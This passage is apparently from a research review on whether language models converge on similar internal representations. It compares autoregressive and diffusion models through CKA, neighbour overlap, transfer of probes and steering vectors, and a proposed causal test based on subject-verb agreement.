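| Structure in the world | Similarity survives when the models share no text | Models trained on different languages, or on text and images |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Text statistics and structure in the world are the hardest to separate, because text describes the world. For example, Huh and colleagues found that arranging colours by how often their names occur together in text, or by how often the colours occur together in images, gives roughly the same layout as human colour perception. An autoregressive model and a diffusion model trained on the same English text should have similar representations under either explanation, so comparing them could not distinguish the two explanations.

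### Similarity without training

*Convergence Without Understanding* provides the most striking evidence for the transformer-design explanation. On 800 reasoning problems, pairs of untrained language models were more alike than pairs of trained ones. The paper concludes that much of the similarity between trained models comes from their shared architecture, and that training drives models apart. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* made the same comparison for one pair of models, Qwen2 and the encoder of FLAN-T5, using short concepts as inputs. The two studies agree on CKA but not on neighbour overlap:

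| Models and inputs | Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 models, 800 problems | CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| | Neighbour overlap | 0.592 | 0.435 |
| Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, short concepts | CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| | Neighbour overlap | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

Sample size may explain part of the untrained CKA. Unrelated random 4,096-dimensional vectors would have an average CKA of about 0.84 on 800 inputs. The second study used at most 48 concepts. With that few, unrelated random vectors as wide as its models' states would score about 0.94, so its untrained score of 0.81 could arise without any shared structure.

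The neighbour overlap of 0.592 is far above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance, so sample size cannot explain it. The wording of the problems is a more likely cause. An attention head with random weights spreads its attention almost evenly, so the state at the last token contains roughly an average of the earlier tokens' embeddings. Problems that share many words have similar averages in any untrained model, and the 800 problems came from four benchmarks with very different wording. The short concepts shared few words, which would explain why untrained models showed little overlap on them.

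Given the untrained scores, a CKA of 0.612 between trained models is not by itself evidence that they learned anything in common. But the architecture does not necessarily explain the 0.612 either, because untrained models may group problems by their words and trained models by their meaning, and these two kinds of grouping could produce scores of any relative size. A fairer test would use texts with the same words in a different order, such as "The key opened the old door" and "The old key opened the door". Untrained models would have little basis for distinguishing these texts, so agreement between trained models would be better evidence of learning.

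Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, found that training makes models' internal representations more similar. For each of 1,456 words, they calculated the direction in a layer's hidden states that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They then compared how these directions were arranged in 23 autoregressive models from five families, using a version of CKA that corrects for sample size. In late layers, models from different families scored 0.78 on average, compared with 0.002 when the words were shuffled. Replacing the transformer layers with random ones, but keeping each model's trained output vectors, lowered the score to 0.57. The trained output vectors probably account for much of that 0.57, so it overstates what the architecture contributes.

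### Similarity at different depths

*Convergence Without Understanding* also argues that models represent their input similarly but reason from it differently. The study divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA similarity between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. Models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). This fits poorly with the Platonic hypothesis, which predicts the most similarity where models represent the world well. In mathematics the pattern was reversed, with similarity of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The paper suggests that few methods lead to a correct answer in arithmetic, so successful models have to work alike.

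The depth result may not generalise. The same study reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the dividing layer. Murphy and Brostow found the reverse trend, with the similarity of word directions rising from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. Both results could be correct, because the first study measured the states for whole problems and the second measured the directions that produce single words. But a study of LLaDA and Llama 3 should not assume that the early layers will match best.

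### Architecture, model family and inherited weights

Comparisons across architectures are evidence against the transformer-design explanation. Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, compared 43 language models from 10 families, including transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models such as Mamba. They ran about 7,700 generated sentences through each model and measured how much 12 linguistic features, such as the type of relative clause, explained the distances between the model's internal states for different sentences. Two layers count as similar if the same features explain these distances in both, even if their raw vectors differ.

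Release date best predicted which models were similar, and model family was second. Size mattered less, and architecture class added little once the other properties were known. In one example, layer 14 of Pythia-6.9B closely matched a layer of the much smaller Mamba-790M but was far from layer 16 of Qwen3-4B, although Pythia and Qwen3 are both transformers.

Jalouzot and colleagues treat release date as a stand-in for everything that changes between generations of models, including training data and methods. Their result therefore fits the text-statistics explanation better than the transformer-design one. But all 43 models, including the recurrent ones, learned to predict the next token using only the tokens before it. The study shows that similar representations do not require the same architecture, but it cannot show whether they require the same training objective or reading direction.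 Adding the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream to the comparison would begin to answer this. The study uses only the state at the last token, so researchers would need to choose carefully which diffusion states to compare.

Inherited weights can preserve structure. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that steering vectors trained to improve mathematics usually kept some of their benefit when moved between Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned and mathematics versions. A similar result for Qwen2.5 and Dream would be unsurprising, and weak evidence about diffusion models in general. Kuiper and Bagheri's converted models offer a better test because they have four different parents. If the four diffusion models are more like one another than their parents are, diffusion training must have added something in common. Inheritance is the simpler explanation if each model mainly resembles its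 own parent.

### Shared text or a shared world

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, showed that models can develop similar internal states without training on any of the same text. They generated two artificial languages from multi-level grammars. The languages shared the upper levels, which represent meaning, but used different symbols and rules at the lower levels. The researchers trained a separate transformer on each language and compared the models' states on translated sentence pairs.

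The two models were most similar in their middle layers, and the similarity grew as the languages shared more levels. The architecture cannot explain that growth because it stayed the same throughout. Matching symbol frequencies cannot explain it either, because the languages had no symbols in common. The similarity grew because of the hidden structure that generated both languages. This supports the idea behind the Platonic hypothesis, though the researchers built the shared structure themselves.

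The study also suggests why autoregressive and diffusion models might learn the same representations. The best way to predict the next token in such a language is belief propagation, an algorithm that infers the hidden upper-level symbols from the visible tokens. Doshi and colleagues note that earlier work found it is also the best method for diffusion models on this type of data. Inferring the same hidden symbols would therefore help both kinds of model predict tokens, although they would infer them from different visible tokens. Researchers could test this directly by training one of each on the same artificial language, since they would know the correct hidden symbols.

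In real language, pairwise word statistics explain only part of the similarity. When Murphy and Brostow removed what co-occurrence counts and GloVe word vectors (which are based on such counts) could predict, the similarity between language models fell only from 0.78 to 0.72. The remaining similarity could still come from more complex patterns in text, so they also tested image classifiers that had never been given text. They fitted a rotation on some class names and used it to map word directions from language models into the classifiers. The mapped directions raised the score of the matching class, even for names not used in the fit. Directions from the classifiers also worked in the language models.

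This is probably the best evidence that the shared structure reflects the world, but the effect was modest. The transferred directions had 20 to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions, and about two-thirds of the effect on the classifiers also applied to closely related classes. The classifiers were also trained on labels people chose. Image models trained without labels did not match the language models in this way, so the shared structure may partly be the categories people use.

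Some differences between models may be noise from limited data. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that representations of frequent words are more similar across language and text-embedding models than those of rare words. They propose that models represent the same attributes of an object but with different strengths, partly because their objectives differ. This suggests comparing autoregressive and diffusion models on common and rare words. Their differences should shrink for common words if they are mostly noise, but remain if the objective causes them.

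### Shared relations and shared distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models agree only about which inputs are related or also about how far apart they are. Earlier comparisons had confused this question with whether models agree only about close neighbours or about the whole set. The paper therefore added a global measure that ignores distances. It counts the links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. A model's minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all inputs with the smallest total length.

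For 204 pairs of a vision and a language model, this overlap was above chance and generally grew with model size, as neighbour overlap did. They then gave each shared link a weight that fell as the two models disagreed about its length:

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log d_A - \log d_B|}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the link's lengths in the two models, after scaling, and a smaller $\tau$ demands closer agreement.

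| $\tau$ | Weight if lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour score kept | Spanning-tree score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The growth with model size also weakened as the requirement became stricter. You et al. conclude that models converge much more on relations than on distances. Still, the distances are not very different. The percentages in the table are roughly what we would expect if two models' lengths for a shared link typically differed by 15 to 20%, and at a $\tau$ of 0.01, even a 5% difference counts as almost complete disagreement.

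If autoregressive and diffusion models also share nearest neighbors but not distances, a search for the most similar texts would give similar results in both, but a rule such as "treat texts closer than 0.3 as duplicates" would need a different threshold for each. You et al. tested only vision with language and video with text, so distances might match more closely between two models that learn from the same text.

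### What a shared state represents

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that similarity between states does not show what the states represent. They draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose a brain state usually occurs when a person sees a dog, but sometimes when they see a horse in poor light. The correlation alone cannot settle whether the state represents dogs and is occasionally wrong, or represents "a dog or a horse in poor light".

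Features in two language models can also match perfectly while representing different things. Suppose a feature in LLaDA and one in Llama 3 are both active at the last word of "The key opened the old door". Each could represent doors, the word "door" or the object of a verb. If these always occur together in the test sentences, comparing when the features are active won't show whether they represent the same thing.

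One philosophical response is that a state's content depends on its function, including how the rest of the system uses it. Landau and Keren favour versions of this view in which the function can come from learning as well as from evolution. For a language model, this means studying what later layers do with a state. This is especially important here because the two training objectives could give similar vectors different functions. An autoregressive model uses its state at "old" to predict "door", while a diffusion model with "old" visible may use its state there only to help fill other positions.

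The objection applies mainly to the claim that models are converging on reality itself. Landau and Keren accept that the evidence is compatible with a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. Finding such similarity between autoregressive and diffusion models would still be interesting, because their objectives do not obviously require it.

### Expecting findings to carry over

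*Convergence Without Understanding* proposes a rule for when interpretability findings should generalise. Findings about how models process their input, such as induction heads, should hold across architectures, while findings about reasoning in late layers probably will not. Comparisons of autoregressive and diffusion models only partly fit this rule. Small diffusion models have induction heads, but they gather information from both neighbours of a mask before searching for a match. Attention sinks can form in early layers, yet blocking a single one ruins Llama 3.1's accuracy and hardly affects LLaDA's.

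Whether a finding depends on causal attention may be a better guide to whether it carries over to diffusion models. A fixed attention sink at the first token and a summary of the prompt at its last token both make sense when each position can use only earlier ones. LLaDA attends in both directions, so there is little reason to expect either. Copying from an earlier passage is useful under both training objectives, so some version of it is likely to appear in both kinds of model, even if the components and positions involved differ.

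There is more reason to expect findings to carry over to converted models. Kuiper and Bagheri's conversions left the feed-forward blocks unchanged, so if a researcher has found which of those blocks store a fact in Llama 3.1, the same blocks are a sensible place to look for it in the converted model. LLaDA was not converted from another model, so a finding about Llama 3 is only a hypothesis about LLaDA.

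### Moving probes and steering directions

A probe can fail in a second model even when the two models arrange their inputs identically. Suppose a probe reads the first number of model A's state, which is (1, 0) for "The keys" and (−1, 0) for "The key". In model B, the same inputs produce (0, 1) and (0, −1). The CKA between the two sets of states is 1, but A's probe reads 0 for both of B's states. Doshi and colleagues therefore distinguish shared neighbourhoods from shared coordinates, and only shared coordinates let a probe work unchanged in another model. Dream started with Qwen2.5's coordinates, so researchers could try Qwen2.5's probes on it directly. For LLaDA and Llama 3, they would first have to fit a map or retrain the probe, then check the result at several mask ratios, because the mask ratio changes what LLaDA's states contain.

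Steering directions have the same problem with coordinates, but there is good evidence that a fitted map can solve it between autoregressive models. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the directions of 300 other words between models from different families. They then compared how each transferred direction and the receiving model's own direction affected about 2,500 other words. The rank correlation between these effects was 0.72 in late layers, compared with 0.78 for the best linear map and about zero for a rotation fitted to shuffled words. Jiralerspong and Bricken used their crosscoder's shared features to transfer a direction for sycophancy from Llama to Qwen, although they had found the direction without the crosscoder. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) uses a similar approach to steer large models with directions found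 in smaller ones from the same family.

*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin et al., 2025) seems to be the only published test of whether steering directions transfer between a diffusion and an autoregressive language model. It found that a direction from LLaDA did not reliably work in Llama 3. Llama 3 could still have a corresponding direction with different coordinates. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports that fitted maps restored steering between vision-language models whose original directions had a cosine similarity near zero, although the maps did not help every pair.

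### Why similarity needs a causal test

Two models can contain the same information even if only one uses it. Suppose the states of models A and B both include a number that is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later layer of B uses it. A probe would recover this number equally well from both models, and a similarity measure would count it as shared structure. Changing it from −1 to 1 would switch A's next word from "is" to "are" but have no effect on B.

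*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* found a gap of this sort between autoregressive models. A fitted map converted Qwen2's states well enough to pick the right Mistral state out of 20 in half the cases. But when the study inserted a converted state into Mistral during text generation, the output matched the original question in none of 30 trials. With Phi-3-mini as the receiver, the output matched in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when the inserted state came from the wrong question.

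*Convergence Without Understanding* makes a similar argument about information on whether an answer will be correct. Probes for correctness carried over between models with 66% accuracy, but removing this information from the states changed only 1.5 to 5.5% of answers. However, always guessing the more common outcome would be right 62.9% of the time, so the probes found little shared information. They may also have detected mainly how hard a problem was, which a model does not need to represent to solve it. The result therefore does not show that models make little use of their other shared information.

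A causal test between Llama 3 and LLaDA could use subject–verb agreement:

1. Find a direction in Llama 3 that makes it more likely to continue "The key on the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is".
2. Fit a map from Llama 3's states to LLaDA's on other texts, pairing states that predict the same word from the same visible words.
3. Carry the direction into LLaDA, add it to the states for "The key on the cabinet □" and measure the change in the prediction at □ in a single forward pass.
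4. Repeat step 3 with LLaDA's own direction for plural subjects, a random direction of the same length, and a direction carried by a map fitted to shuffled pairs.

Steering in a single pass keeps the size of the intervention comparable, whereas steering a full diffusion generation changes the states again at every step. Steering with LLaDA's own direction tests whether this kind of intervention works in LLaDA at all. If LLaDA's own direction works and the carried direction does not, either the map is poor or the two models represent number differently. A more flexible map would help separate these possibilities. If neither direction works, we learn nothing from the test about what the models share.
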